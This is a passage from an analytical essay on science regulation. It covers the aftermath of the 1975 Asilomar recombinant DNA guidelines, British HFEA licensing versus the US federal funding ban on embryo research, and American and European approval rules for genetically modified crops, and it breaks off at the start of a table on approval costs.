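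Berg's defence is convincing for the moratorium, because a small chance of a cancer epidemic justified stopping two types of experiment for seven months. It is less convincing for the rules on viruses, which until the revision required a P4 laboratory for cloning fragments of viruses that researchers could handle whole under lighter precautions.

The clearest benefit was safer everyday laboratory practice, which was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. Molecular biology was growing fast, and many newcomers had never learned to handle microbes. In 1973, after an earlier and smaller Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses, Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had been exposed, though none reported illness. Berg and Church both count better laboratory practice among the most important results of the 1975 meeting.

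The precautions cost money and time and prevented little, but that is not a backfire. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the organisers, suggested that they might have caused harm, because he thought worry about engineered germs had drawn attention away from natural ones, which he considered more promising as weapons. Nobody has measured that effect.

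### The insulin race

Watson complained that for a couple of years he had thought about regulations instead of science. The delay affected some researchers more than others. Mertz had the materials to become the first person to clone a gene but gave up the chance. Yi argues that the suspension of tumour-virus work created an opening for Cohen and Boyer, who used DNA that raised fewer safety concerns. Cohen and Boyer both signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause. Four months later, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. The application named neither Mertz nor Morrow as an inventor, although Morrow was the first author of the frog paper.

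The race to clone the gene for human insulin shows more directly how the rules affected competition. The main contenders were Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, and Genentech, which Boyer founded with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976. The rules required a P4 laboratory for cloning insulin DNA from human cells, and few existed.

Goodman's group began with the rat gene and broke the rules. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, used a plasmid called pBR322, believing that NIH had cleared it. NIH had approved the plasmid but not yet certified it, which was a separate step. The group discovered the error on 4 February, continued to study the clones until early March, and eventually destroyed them. It then published an experiment that used a certified plasmid, but the experiment came so soon after the certification that some people doubted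 the group's account. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Gilbert's group took its insulin work to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British biological warfare centre, but cloned only rat genes there.

Boyer wanted to avoid P4 work. The guidelines were strict about human DNA because a fragment cut from a chromosome might contain an unknown virus. The strict levels did not apply to a gene that chemists had built from scratch, since it contained only what they had put there. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, of the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to synthesise an insulin gene. They practised on a smaller hormone, somatostatin, and announced their success that December. In September 1978 Genentech's bacteria made human insulin, and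 the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with the firm. Riggs later said the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan".

Yi suggests that without Asilomar someone else might have won, which is plausible but hard to test. Insulin is a short protein whose gene chemists could synthesize in 1977, and Genentech might have chosen synthesis anyway. The rules did not entrench an incumbent, since the winner was a two-year-old company and Lilly, which dominated the American insulin market, came to it for the technology. The guidelines also partly worked as intended, because they made the more predictable method the easier one to use. The delay cannot have been long, since people were receiving bacterial insulin in clinical trials by 1980.

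The rules were harder on laboratories that lacked the required containment rooms. MIT already had a P3 laboratory in 1977, but Harvard did not. Until Harvard finished building one, its biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York or farther away. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility that soon became obsolete as the rules relaxed.

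### Companies outside the guidelines

Critics worried most about companies, because NIH had no authority over them. Protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum in 1977 carried a sign reading "public debate before private profit". Stanford suggested that it could fill the gap by requiring companies that licensed its patented method to follow the guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that this regulated anyone, and the breach at UCSF happened even though NIH funded the university.

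Grace found that companies apparently always followed the guidelines, often more carefully than universities did. They had more money for safety and more to lose from an accident or a lawsuit. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, also say that firms complied voluntarily. "Always" is probably too strong, because nobody was inspecting companies on NIH's behalf. Genentech's early insulin work is weak evidence of voluntary compliance, because the company did it in Boyer's university laboratory, which the guidelines covered. Cetus stayed in Emeryville, California, after the town passed its own rules, hoping that nobody would enforce them.

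### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Some towns made their own rules without waiting for Congress. The best-known rules came from Cambridge, the home of Harvard and MIT. In June 1976 a local newspaper reported that Harvard planned a P3 laboratory that some of its own biologists thought unsafe. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, called public hearings. That summer the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work and appointed a citizen review board, whose members included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor.

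The board met twice a week through the autumn and heard scientists explain their work. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research continue. The ordinance that followed in February required strict conformity with the NIH guidelines, banned P4 work and created a city biohazards committee to oversee laboratories. Baltimore complained to his university that experiments legal under NIH's rules were now illegal in Cambridge.

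Many people expected such rules to drive the industry away, and at first they did drive out some work. Gilbert went to Porton Down partly because he expected delays in Cambridge, though the laboratory at Porton Down was more secure. In California, Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco to avoid the protests in Berkeley. The New York Times reported in 1982 that the industry had grown faster in California because rules there were looser than in Massachusetts towns.

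Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, uses company and city records to tell a different story. Biogen, which Gilbert had co-founded, looked for an American site in 1980. An investor warned against Cambridge because of its biohazards committee. But Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers found that officials in neighbouring Malden were uneasy too. A Biogen executive in Geneva preferred Cambridge, despite its stricter rules, because the city had already been through its dispute over recombinant DNA.

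Biogen even helped to restore the rules. Its enquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978. The company accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but objected to a full permit review every year, which could have closed a plant that had cost millions. The revised ordinance of April 1981 provided for annual inspections instead.

The Genetics Institute, founded by the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, first looked for a laboratory site in places without recombinant DNA rules. In early 1981 about 200 residents of Somerville, next to Cambridge, attended a meeting about its plans. Ptashne had said he would swallow anything the laboratory made, but this did not reassure them. The city refused a permit and considered banning the work, and the company gave up the site. It then chose a hospital district in Boston, where neighbours who were already fighting a power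 plant organised against it, and the city wrote an ordinance much like Cambridge's. The company settled in Cambridge in 1982.

On 4 June that year, a technician at Biogen accidentally poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink while the company was negotiating for a pilot plant that would grow bacteria in volumes 100 times larger than the city allowed. Biogen said the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president ended up sampling water from the sewers and answering questions from officials. The plant opened a year later, and at the ceremony Vellucci joked about its tax payments.

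Lenders also came to value the rules. Laboratories could cost four times as much to build as offices and were hard to convert, and a local protest could delay a project for months. Banks and landlords began asking the city's committee for proof that a company had passed its review. In the early 1990s the industry's association, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, offered towns a model ordinance similar to Cambridge's. By 2024 some ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world.

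The rules did not drive the industry away, but it doesn't follow that they built it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* credits the ordinance and the public debate with creating conditions in which research could thrive. But the San Francisco Bay Area developed a major industry under looser rules, and both places had the universities that founders wanted to be near. Scheffler's best evidence is the contrast between Cambridge and its neighbours, where the Genetics Institute lost one site and much time at another because there were no settled rules. Even that contrast depends on the public already being frightened, partly because scientists themselves had raised the alarm. One Somerville alderman asked how residents should feel if experts had found the work frightening five years earlier.

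### What Asilomar left out

Critics of Asilomar usually object to its agenda and its guest list. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, shows that scientists and the public had been arguing since the 1960s about cloning people and redesigning human heredity. The meeting narrowed this debate to laboratory accidents. In his opening remarks, Baltimore excluded the genetic engineering of humans and military use from discussion. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but did not. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the participants that such decisions needed public involvement.

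Baltimore and Berg told Grace that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They said scientists were not qualified to settle moral questions for everyone else and had no control over germ warfare. Berg added that the many journalists present kept it from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to live with. Admitting the press let the public learn what scientists had decided but gave it no say. The Cambridge review board is good evidence that excluding the public was overcautious. Its members were mostly not scientists, and they allowed most of the research under rules only somewhat stricter than NIH's.

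The defenders have the stronger argument on military use. After the fall of the Soviet Union, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. This breached the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after Asilomar, and a government willing to break a treaty would hardly have obeyed a resolution by biologists. Baltimore did write to the American arms control agency after the meeting to ask whether the treaty covered such work.

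Commerce is the more serious omission. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* stated that the new techniques had no practical application yet, though the organisers expected some. Stanford had filed its patent application three months before the meeting. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Genentech opened fourteen months after the meeting, and the rules that grew out of Asilomar did not bind it. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge board, complained that the participants had assessed only the experiments they wanted to do themselves.

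Scientists who reassessed Asilomar at its fiftieth anniversary in 2025 judged it more favorably than historians did. Imperiale and Casadevall, both microbiologists, say the fears were "greatly overstated" but call the process a remarkable success because the rules loosened as knowledge grew and useful products followed. Yi faults the moratorium for ignoring commercial motives and for leaving pioneers such as Mertz to bear the burden. Marken, in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an account of one strand of an anniversary conference, points out that the scientists of 1975 largely equated safety with keeping engineered organisms inside a laboratory, which offers little guidance on organisms designed to live outside one.

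## Embryo research and IVF: licensing in Britain, a funding ban in the United States

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. In IVF, doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilise them in a dish and place one or more embryos in her womb. The process often leaves spare embryos, so governments had to decide whether scientists could experiment on them. They also had to decide who would oversee the clinics. Britain made unlicensed work a crime, while the United States withheld federal money and passed very little law about the work itself.

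### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day limit

In 1982 the British government set up a committee under Mary Warnock, a philosopher and former headmistress (Progress Educational Trust, *Meeting Mary Warnock*). Some people thought human life deserved full protection from fertilisation, while others would have allowed research for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017), the committee looked for a rule both sides could accept rather than trying to decide who was right.

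The Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984) conceded that, because an embryo develops continuously, there is no single biological stage at which research ought to stop. It still wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety. Some witnesses argued that only pain mattered and would have allowed research until shortly before the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close at 22 or 23 days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested a limit of 17 days, and the British Medical Association suggested 14.

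The committee chose 14 days because of the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about 15 days. The developmental biologist Anne McLaren, a committee member, had proposed the limit. Before the streak forms, an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. McLaren said she would pick the streak's appearance as the point "when I began being me". Warnock also wanted a fixed number of days for a practical reason, because "everyone can count up to 14", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

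The committee split nine to seven on whether scientists should be allowed to create embryos purely for research. Three of its sixteen members opposed all embryo research, and four more accepted research on spare embryos only. The other nine argued that nobody could study fertilisation, or learn whether frozen eggs were safe to use, without creating some embryos. The committee agreed that the most urgent step was to set up an independent licensing authority with a lay chair and its own inspectors.

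### From voluntary approval to the 1990 Act

Parliament took six years to create that authority and nearly banned the research first. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban it, but opponents used up the time available for the bill. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, later renamed the Interim Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and approved research projects under guidelines close to Warnock's. It had no legal powers, but by 1990 it had given Parliament five years of evidence that licensing could work.

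In April 1990 a London team that included Robert Winston reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested before transfer, a method that lets couples avoid passing on some inherited diseases. Days later the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Act also made it a crime to keep an embryo after 14 days or after the primitive streak appeared, whichever came first.

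The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) started work in 1991. It licenses fertility treatment, the storage of eggs, sperm and embryos, and each research project. A research team must show that its purpose is listed in the law and that the work requires human embryos. Inspectors visit public and private clinics and laboratories, and clinics report every treatment cycle to a national register.

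### How American funding lapsed

US federal rules from 1975 barred government money for IVF research until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board first met in 1978. In May 1979, five years before Warnock proposed the same limit, it concluded that research on embryos was acceptable up to 14 days after fertilisation. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the 14-day limit to the board's report and notes that the limit never became American law.

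The board's charter expired in 1980, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services did not renew it and gave no explanation, according to a 1989 report from the National Academies Press. The rule requiring the board's approval stayed in force, so no application could succeed, even though no legislature had voted for a ban. According to Boonstra's *Human Embryo and Fetal Research*, the board disbanded without approving any applications. By one estimate, a revived board would have received more than 100 applications.

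Disputes over abortion hindered attempts to replace the Ethics Advisory Board. Congress created its own ethics board in 1985, but disagreements about abortion kept its advisory committee from meeting until 1988, when little time was left for its work. The health department drafted a charter for a new Ethics Advisory Board that year but never revived the board. Hoke, in *New Funds Possible for Embryo Research*, notes that the moratorium coincided with the presidencies of two Republicans who opposed abortion.

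A Democratic president and Congress removed the requirement in June 1993, and NIH appointed a panel of 19 people to advise on what to fund. *Human Embryo Research* (Stith-Coleman 1998) reports that the panel recommended funding some work, including, in rare cases, research that required creating embryos. NIH's advisory committee accepted the report unanimously on 2 December 1994. The same day President Clinton ruled out money for creating embryos, but left NIH free to fund research on spare ones. On 26 January 1996 Congress barred NIH from spending its budget on research that creates, destroys or endangers embryos, which ended that option too. Congress has renewed the ban every year since.

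### What was left for private clinics

The ban applies only to federal money. A privately funded American laboratory may create and destroy embryos wherever state law allows. *Reproduction and Responsibility* (2004), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, found that state laws ranged from active support to prohibition. Professional societies publish detailed guidelines, but the council called them "hortatory rather than compulsory". It found no enforceable rules aimed directly at the health of children born through IVF.

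Clinics do have some federal obligations. The Congressional Research Service's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Regulation and Oversight* (2026) says that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinics to screen egg and sperm donors for infectious disease and can inspect them without notice. A 1992 law requires clinics to report their results annually to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC lists clinics that fail to report, and 48 of about 500 were missing from the data for 2021. Federal quality rules for medical laboratories cover blood and semen tests but not the laboratories that fertilise eggs and grow embryos, which two private bodies accredit.

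In April 2025 the government dismissed the six-person CDC team that collected data for the reporting system, as Axios' *As Trump administration champions IVF, it cuts key CDC staff* (2025) reported. Congress has since directed the CDC to rebuild the programme.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo research | Licence for every project, whoever pays | No federal licence; no federal money; state laws vary |
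| Time limit | 14 days, in criminal law | None in federal law |
| Fertility clinics | Licensed and inspected by the HFEA | State licences for doctors; FDA rules on donated tissue |
| Embryo laboratories | Covered by the clinic's licence | Accredited by private bodies |
| Babies born through IVF and similar methods | Almost 21,000 in 2023, 1 in 32 births | Over 97,000 in 2021, 1 in 37 births |

### Treatment, twins and stem cells

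Licensing did not hold back IVF treatment in Britain. IVF accounts for a slightly larger share of births there than in the United States, and HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026) reports that the number of IVF patients rose from just over 6,000 in 1991 to more than 52,000 in 2023. The funding ban did not hold back American treatment either. In the early 1990s, when the American moratorium had lasted more than a decade, 14 percent of American treatment cycles led to a live birth, compared with 12.5 percent in England.

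The two countries differed more on multiple births. Twins and triplets are the main medical risk of IVF because they often arrive early, and they usually result from placing several embryos in the womb at once. The HFEA limited how many embryos clinics could place at once, and from 2009 it set clinics a maximum multiple birth rate that fell each year. Britain's multiple birth rate fell from about 24 percent of IVF births in 2008 to about 6 percent in 2019. In 2018 it was about 8 percent, compared with roughly 15 percent in the United States.

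American law does not limit how many embryos a doctor may transfer. In 2008 a California doctor transferred twelve to one patient, who gave birth to octuplets the following January. The state medical board revoked the doctor's licence in 2011. But multiple births were falling in the United States too, as embryo freezing improved and professional guidelines tightened. In Britain the multiple birth rate kept falling after a legal challenge in 2013 led the HFEA to stop enforcing its maximum. Regulation probably brought the fall forward by some years, but doctors would eventually have reduced the rate without it.

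Research is harder to compare, because Britain has never had more than a few dozen licensed embryo projects in a year and nobody counts private American ones. The biggest discovery came from the United States, despite its funding ban. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin used private money to grow the first human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Government lawyers then decided that the ban covered embryos but not cells already taken from them, so NIH could fund work on the cells. President George W. Bush limited that funding in 2001 to cell lines that already existed, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion of state money for stem cell research. American research continued, though more slowly than it might have. British scientists could get public money for work on both the embryos and the cells, and in 2001 Parliament added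 research into serious disease to the permitted purposes.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal disease. In pronuclear transfer, the method used in Britain, doctors fertilise the patient's egg and a donor's egg. They then remove the chromosomes from the donor's egg and replace them with the parents' chromosomes from the patient's egg. The child inherits nearly all its DNA from the parents and healthy mitochondria from the donor.

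In 2015 Parliament became the first legislature to legalise mitochondrial donation. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and approves each patient separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight babies, born to seven women. The level of faulty mitochondrial DNA was 95 to 100 percent lower in six of them than in their mothers' fertilised eggs, and 77 to 88 percent lower in the other two. All eight were developing normally, though a few had early health problems that cleared up or responded to treatment. The team will follow the children for years because the proportion of faulty DNA can rise as a child grows.

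In the United States, a New Jersey clinic had tried a cruder technique in the late 1990s, injecting material from donors' eggs into patients' eggs. More than a dozen babies were born before the FDA began requiring its approval for the procedure in 2001. In December 2015 Congress barred the FDA from considering applications to start a pregnancy using an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The next year a New York doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy after a similar procedure. Zhang had prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where no rules prevented it. Britain supervised its cases and will learn from them, while at least one American case moved abroad because of the restriction.

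### Did withholding money leave the work less supervised?

People warned of this from the beginning. The Ethics Advisory Board's 1979 report suggested that federal involvement could prevent abuse by encouraging well-designed studies. The NIH panel wrote in 1994 that private research would otherwise continue "without consistent ethical and scientific scrutiny". Conditions on grants do not bind people who receive none, which is also why companies had fallen outside NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines.

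The claim is convincing for research. Each of the hundred or so grant applications expected in the 1980s would have gone through federal ethical review, which scientists who funded such work in other ways did not need. But research grants would have done little for patients, because most IVF is treatment rather than research. The 1992 reporting law and the FDA's donor rules apply to private clinics, so Congress could have regulated those clinics further without funding anything.

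The National Health Service does not explain the difference either. Patients pay for 73 percent of British IVF cycles themselves, and the HFEA supervises those cycles the same way as NHS-funded ones. Public medicine may still have made a national regulator easier to accept in Britain in 1990, whereas in the United States the states regulate doctors.

Abortion politics is the more serious rival explanation, because it could have produced both the funding ban and the lack of a licensing law. Many members of Congress believed that destroying an embryo was killing a person, and they were unlikely to vote to license it. Such views existed in Britain too, as the 1985 vote shows. But British supporters had a committee's report and a working voluntary authority to build on, while the American board had closed.

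The funding ban does not count as a backfire. Many of its supporters wanted to keep taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos, and it did that. Some also hoped to reduce the number destroyed, and there is no sign that private laboratories used more embryos than a publicly funded programme would have. But the ban weakened oversight and probably slowed research.

### Objections to the British model

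The most forceful critic is Winston, a pioneer of British IVF. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, he called the HFEA no longer fit for purpose and said that specialists in other countries laughed at it (Hansard, 2026). His laboratory once received an excellent inspection report and, a year later, a terrible one, though it had changed nothing that the inspectors had praised. He blamed a different set of inspectors, some of whom were in private practice and, he said, jealous. His closest colleague, the embryologist Kate Hardy, gave up embryo research as a result. Winston's account is one side of a dispute, but it describes a real drawback of letting one authority decide whether a scientist may work at all.

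Ruth Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, replied that other countries had admired and copied the model and that the United States was seen as the "Wild West" of fertility treatment. She still wants the law rewritten. The HFEA can suspend a clinic's licence, which harms the clinic's patients, but it cannot fine the clinic. It has no authority over online companies that arrange treatment at licensed clinics, such as Apricity, which closed suddenly in December 2024. Parliament has revised the Act only once, in 2008.

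Ten years passed between Parliament's vote on mitochondrial donation and the report of eight births, so complaints about slowness are fair. Some of that time went on approving patients one by one, which seems reasonable for a change that daughters can pass on to their own children. The objection about cost is weaker. Clinics fund most of the HFEA's work through a fee of around £100 for each IVF cycle, a small part of a bill that runs to thousands of pounds. Because the fee is charged per cycle, it does not burden small clinics more than large ones, though preparing for inspections might.

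Critics on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary because nobody can show a moral difference between a 13-day embryo and a 15-day one. Cavaliere thinks they misunderstood the committee's job, which was to keep the public's trust while people disagreed. The critics are right that the exact day is arbitrary, but this is a weak argument against having a limit, because a vaguer rule would be difficult to enforce.

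### Proposals to extend the limit

The 14-day limit barely restricted research for 25 years, because scientists could keep embryos alive in the lab for only about seven days. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States kept them alive for 12 or 13 days. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both teams ended their experiments by day 14. The law required the British team to stop by then, while the American team was following an international norm.

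In November 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the 14-day limit to 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, recommended 30 days. Under its proposal, researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a limit for each project, which the HFEA would write into the licence and enforce. The council argues that research on the third and fourth weeks could help to explain miscarriages and birth defects, because the neural tube closes and the first organs start to form then.

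Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* collects mostly favourable responses from scientists and one sharp objection, from the ethicist Anna Smajdor. She argues that the 14-day rule restrained nobody when Parliament adopted it, and that scientists asked to move it as soon as it began to restrain them. She adds that the public supports a change because scientists promise benefits, and that scientists themselves stand to gain most directly. She is right about the timing. The red flag laws set speed limits that suited slow machines and became obsolete as machines improved, but the 14-day limit rested on a moral judgement, which better methods of growing embryos do not change. The case for moving it has to rest on the benefits, which are plausible but so far unproven.

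Public opinion is also disputed. The campaign group Right To Life UK reports that 97 percent of the 4,779 members of the public who answered an HFEA consultation question opposed loosening the existing safeguards around embryo experiments. That question was broader than the 14-day limit. People also chose whether to answer, and opponents had more reason to. The council held discussions with a varied group of the public, including a summit of 110 people, who heard the arguments before giving their views.

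In 1984, even witnesses who cared only about pain would have set a cautious limit at 22 or 23 days. A 30-day limit would go past that. Only Parliament can change the limit, and in June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that it had no time for fertility legislation in the current session.

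## Approval rules for genetically modified crops

Unlike embryos, which stay in a laboratory or clinic, genetically modified (GM) crops grow in open fields and their harvest crosses borders. Scientists make them by inserting genes, often from another species, into a plant instead of crossing it with a relative. Farmers first planted GM crops on a large scale in 1996. By 2012 they were growing them on 170 million hectares in 28 countries, according to Phillips and Williams's *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (2023). Most of that area was maize, soybeans, cotton or canola (a form of oilseed rape) that could survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that ate it. The United States regulated these crops under existing laws. The European Union (EU) wrote new laws and then approved no new GM crop for more than five years.

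### The American framework of 1986

Opponents sued when NIH began to allow exceptions to its ban on outdoor releases of engineered organisms. In May 1984 a federal judge blocked the first planned outdoor test, of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. That spring the Reagan administration set up a working group to decide who should oversee engineered products.

The group concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), these laws could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than new legislation could, and the group wanted to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry". Supporters of airline licensing in the 1930s had also argued that a young industry needed help, but they wanted the government to keep competitors out.

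Under the framework, a product's use determines which agency reviews it. The FDA handles food, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles pesticides, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), handles plants. All three review maize that makes its own insecticide.

APHIS had no law on GM crops, so it regulated them under old laws against plant pests, which are organisms such as insects, fungi and viruses that damage plants. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) describes the rules, which date from 1987. APHIS regulates an engineered plant if the plant itself, the source of the new DNA or the organism used to insert it is a plant pest. Most early GM crops met this test because scientists usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumours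 in plants. Developers need APHIS's permission for field trials. To sell the crop freely, they must then petition for "nonregulated status" and show that it poses no pest risk.

Ecologists and microbiologists immediately criticised the framework. According to a 1987 law review article by Fogelman, representatives of their professional societies warned that some harmful products could miss full review, and the agencies' powers overlapped in some places and left gaps in others.

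### Monsanto asks for regulation

Monsanto, a chemical company in St Louis that became the largest seller of GM traits, wanted federal rules before it had any GM food to sell. The New York Times reported in January 2001 that four Monsanto executives had visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 to ask for them. According to the newspaper, they did so because they expected shoppers to accept GM food only if the government had vouched for it. Henry Miller, who had worked on biotechnology at the FDA, suspected a different motive. *The Frankenfood Myth*, his 2004 book with Gregory Conko, argued that large companies favoured heavy regulation partly because smaller rivals could not afford it.

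The evidence is better for the first motive, reassurance. It comes from people who were at the meeting, though they were recalling it some fourteen years later. In 1992 the FDA decided to treat GM foods like any other food and made safety consultations voluntary. The industry welcomed this, which would be odd if companies wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors. The meeting did not produce the framework, which the president approved on 20 June 1986, months before the meeting (Reagan Library, 1986), but it may have influenced the detailed rules of 1987. Even if Monsanto wanted rules for reassurance, they could still shelter it from competitors later.

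### The European directives

Directive 90/220, which the European Community adopted in April 1990, required approval before anyone released a genetically modified organism. It defined such an organism as one whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. A company applied to one member country. Even if that country's regulators were satisfied, other members could object, which sent the decision to a vote among national governments.

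In 2001, Directive 2001/18 replaced Directive 90/220. The new directive limited approvals to ten years before renewal and required companies to monitor their crops after putting them on the market. Both directives exempted mutagenesis, an older method in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not extend to gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding foreign DNA.

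### Method or trait

The European definition is method-based, because it depends on how the plant was made. Canada has the best-known trait-based rule, which depends on what the plant can do. Since the 1990s, Canadian regulators have reviewed any plant with a new trait that might affect safety, including conventionally bred ones.

| Plant | EU directives | APHIS plant-pest rules | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
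| Maize with an insecticide gene inserted by *Agrobacterium* | Approval needed | Approval needed | Review |
| Canola that tolerates a weedkiller after chemical mutation | Exempt | Exempt | Review |
| Grass that tolerates a weedkiller, with genes shot in on metal particles and no pest DNA | Approval needed | Exempt | Review |
| Crop with one of its own genes switched off by editing | Approval needed | Usually exempt | Review only if the trait is new |

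The American framework was supposed to judge products by their use, but the plant-pest test depends largely on how a crop was made. In 2011 the lawn-care company Scotts got APHIS to agree that the agency had no authority over a weedkiller-tolerant bluegrass, because Scotts had used no plant pest to make it. In 2016 APHIS reached the same conclusion about a mushroom that a Pennsylvania scientist had gene-edited to brown more slowly.

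Conko (2010) argues that oversight should depend on the new organism's risk, since either kind of breeding can occasionally produce a dangerous plant. The canola in the table supports this, because its pollen can carry the tolerance to wild relatives however the breeder produced the plant. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies likewise recommended judging the plant rather than the process used to produce it.

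Officials can apply a method-based rule early on, before anyone knows which traits will cause trouble, whereas a trait-based rule requires some idea of what to look for. But methods change, and the European definition came to cover gene editing much as the Locomotive Acts had come to cover petrol tricycles.

### The European halt, 1998 to 2004

European approvals of GM crops stopped in October 1998, though no law ordered the halt. Two years earlier, the British government had admitted that eating beef from cattle with BSE had probably given people a fatal brain disease, after officials had said for years that the beef was safe. Many Europeans no longer trusted what officials told them about food. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The halt ended in May 2004,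 after those rules took effect, when the European Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, and that six member countries had banned approved products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether the EU could require approval in advance.

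The ruling had little effect on what European farmers planted. Since the halt, the EU has approved one new GM crop for planting, a starch potato, and a court annulled that approval in 2013. Since 2015, member countries have been able to ban cultivation without claiming a safety risk, and more than half have done so. The only GM crop European farmers grow, mostly in Spain, is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. European livestock, however, eat large amounts of imported GM soy.

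Research also fell sharply during the halt. The Commission's Joint Research Centre found in 2003 that applications for field trials had fallen by 76 percent since 1998, and that 39 percent of the companies and institutes it surveyed had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years. Their stated reasons included legal uncertainty and doubtful demand. British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products in 1999, so companies would have cancelled some projects under any rules.

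The halt may also have protected European companies. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman argued in 2004 that Europe's chemical companies had less to gain from GM crops than Monsanto did, because the crops threatened their pesticide sales. The companies therefore had an incentive to tolerate the halt, but public distrust explains the halt well enough on its own.

### How an approval cost can entrench

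Approval is a fixed compliance cost, so companies recover it faster on widely planted crops. Suppose, using invented prices, that approval costs $10 million and the company recovers it by charging farmers $10 an acre each year. It would need a million acre-years, such as 100,000 acres for ten years. American farmers plant roughly 90 million acres of maize a year, so a trait on 5 percent of the crop would recover the cost within one season. They plant only about 300,000 acres of lettuce, so even a trait on a fifth of the crop would take almost 17 years, which is most of the life of a patent.

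Lettuce growers could afford a higher fee than the illustration assumes, because an acre of lettuce sells for more than ten times as much as an acre of maize. At $50 an acre, the company would recover its money in a little over three years. A high-value crop grown on few acres can therefore cover the cost if growers are confident that shops will buy the harvest.

Approval can also cost more than a company would earn from GM maize in a small country. Phillips and Williams cite estimates that approval of the first GM trait in a crop costs $500,000 to $5 million in a developing country. They calculate that a company earning $10 a hectare could not recover even the lowest of these costs within ten years in at least 40 countries that grow maize. They add that regulators have explicitly rejected few if any GM crops on safety grounds. In many countries, companies have never applied for approval.

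### What approval has cost

Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2006), in *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops*, noted that people called approval slow and expensive but that nobody had measured its cost. They published estimates the next year. Biotech companies later commissioned their own surveys from the consultancies Phillips McDougall (2011) and AgbioInvestor (2022).

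| Study | Approval cost of one GM trait | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
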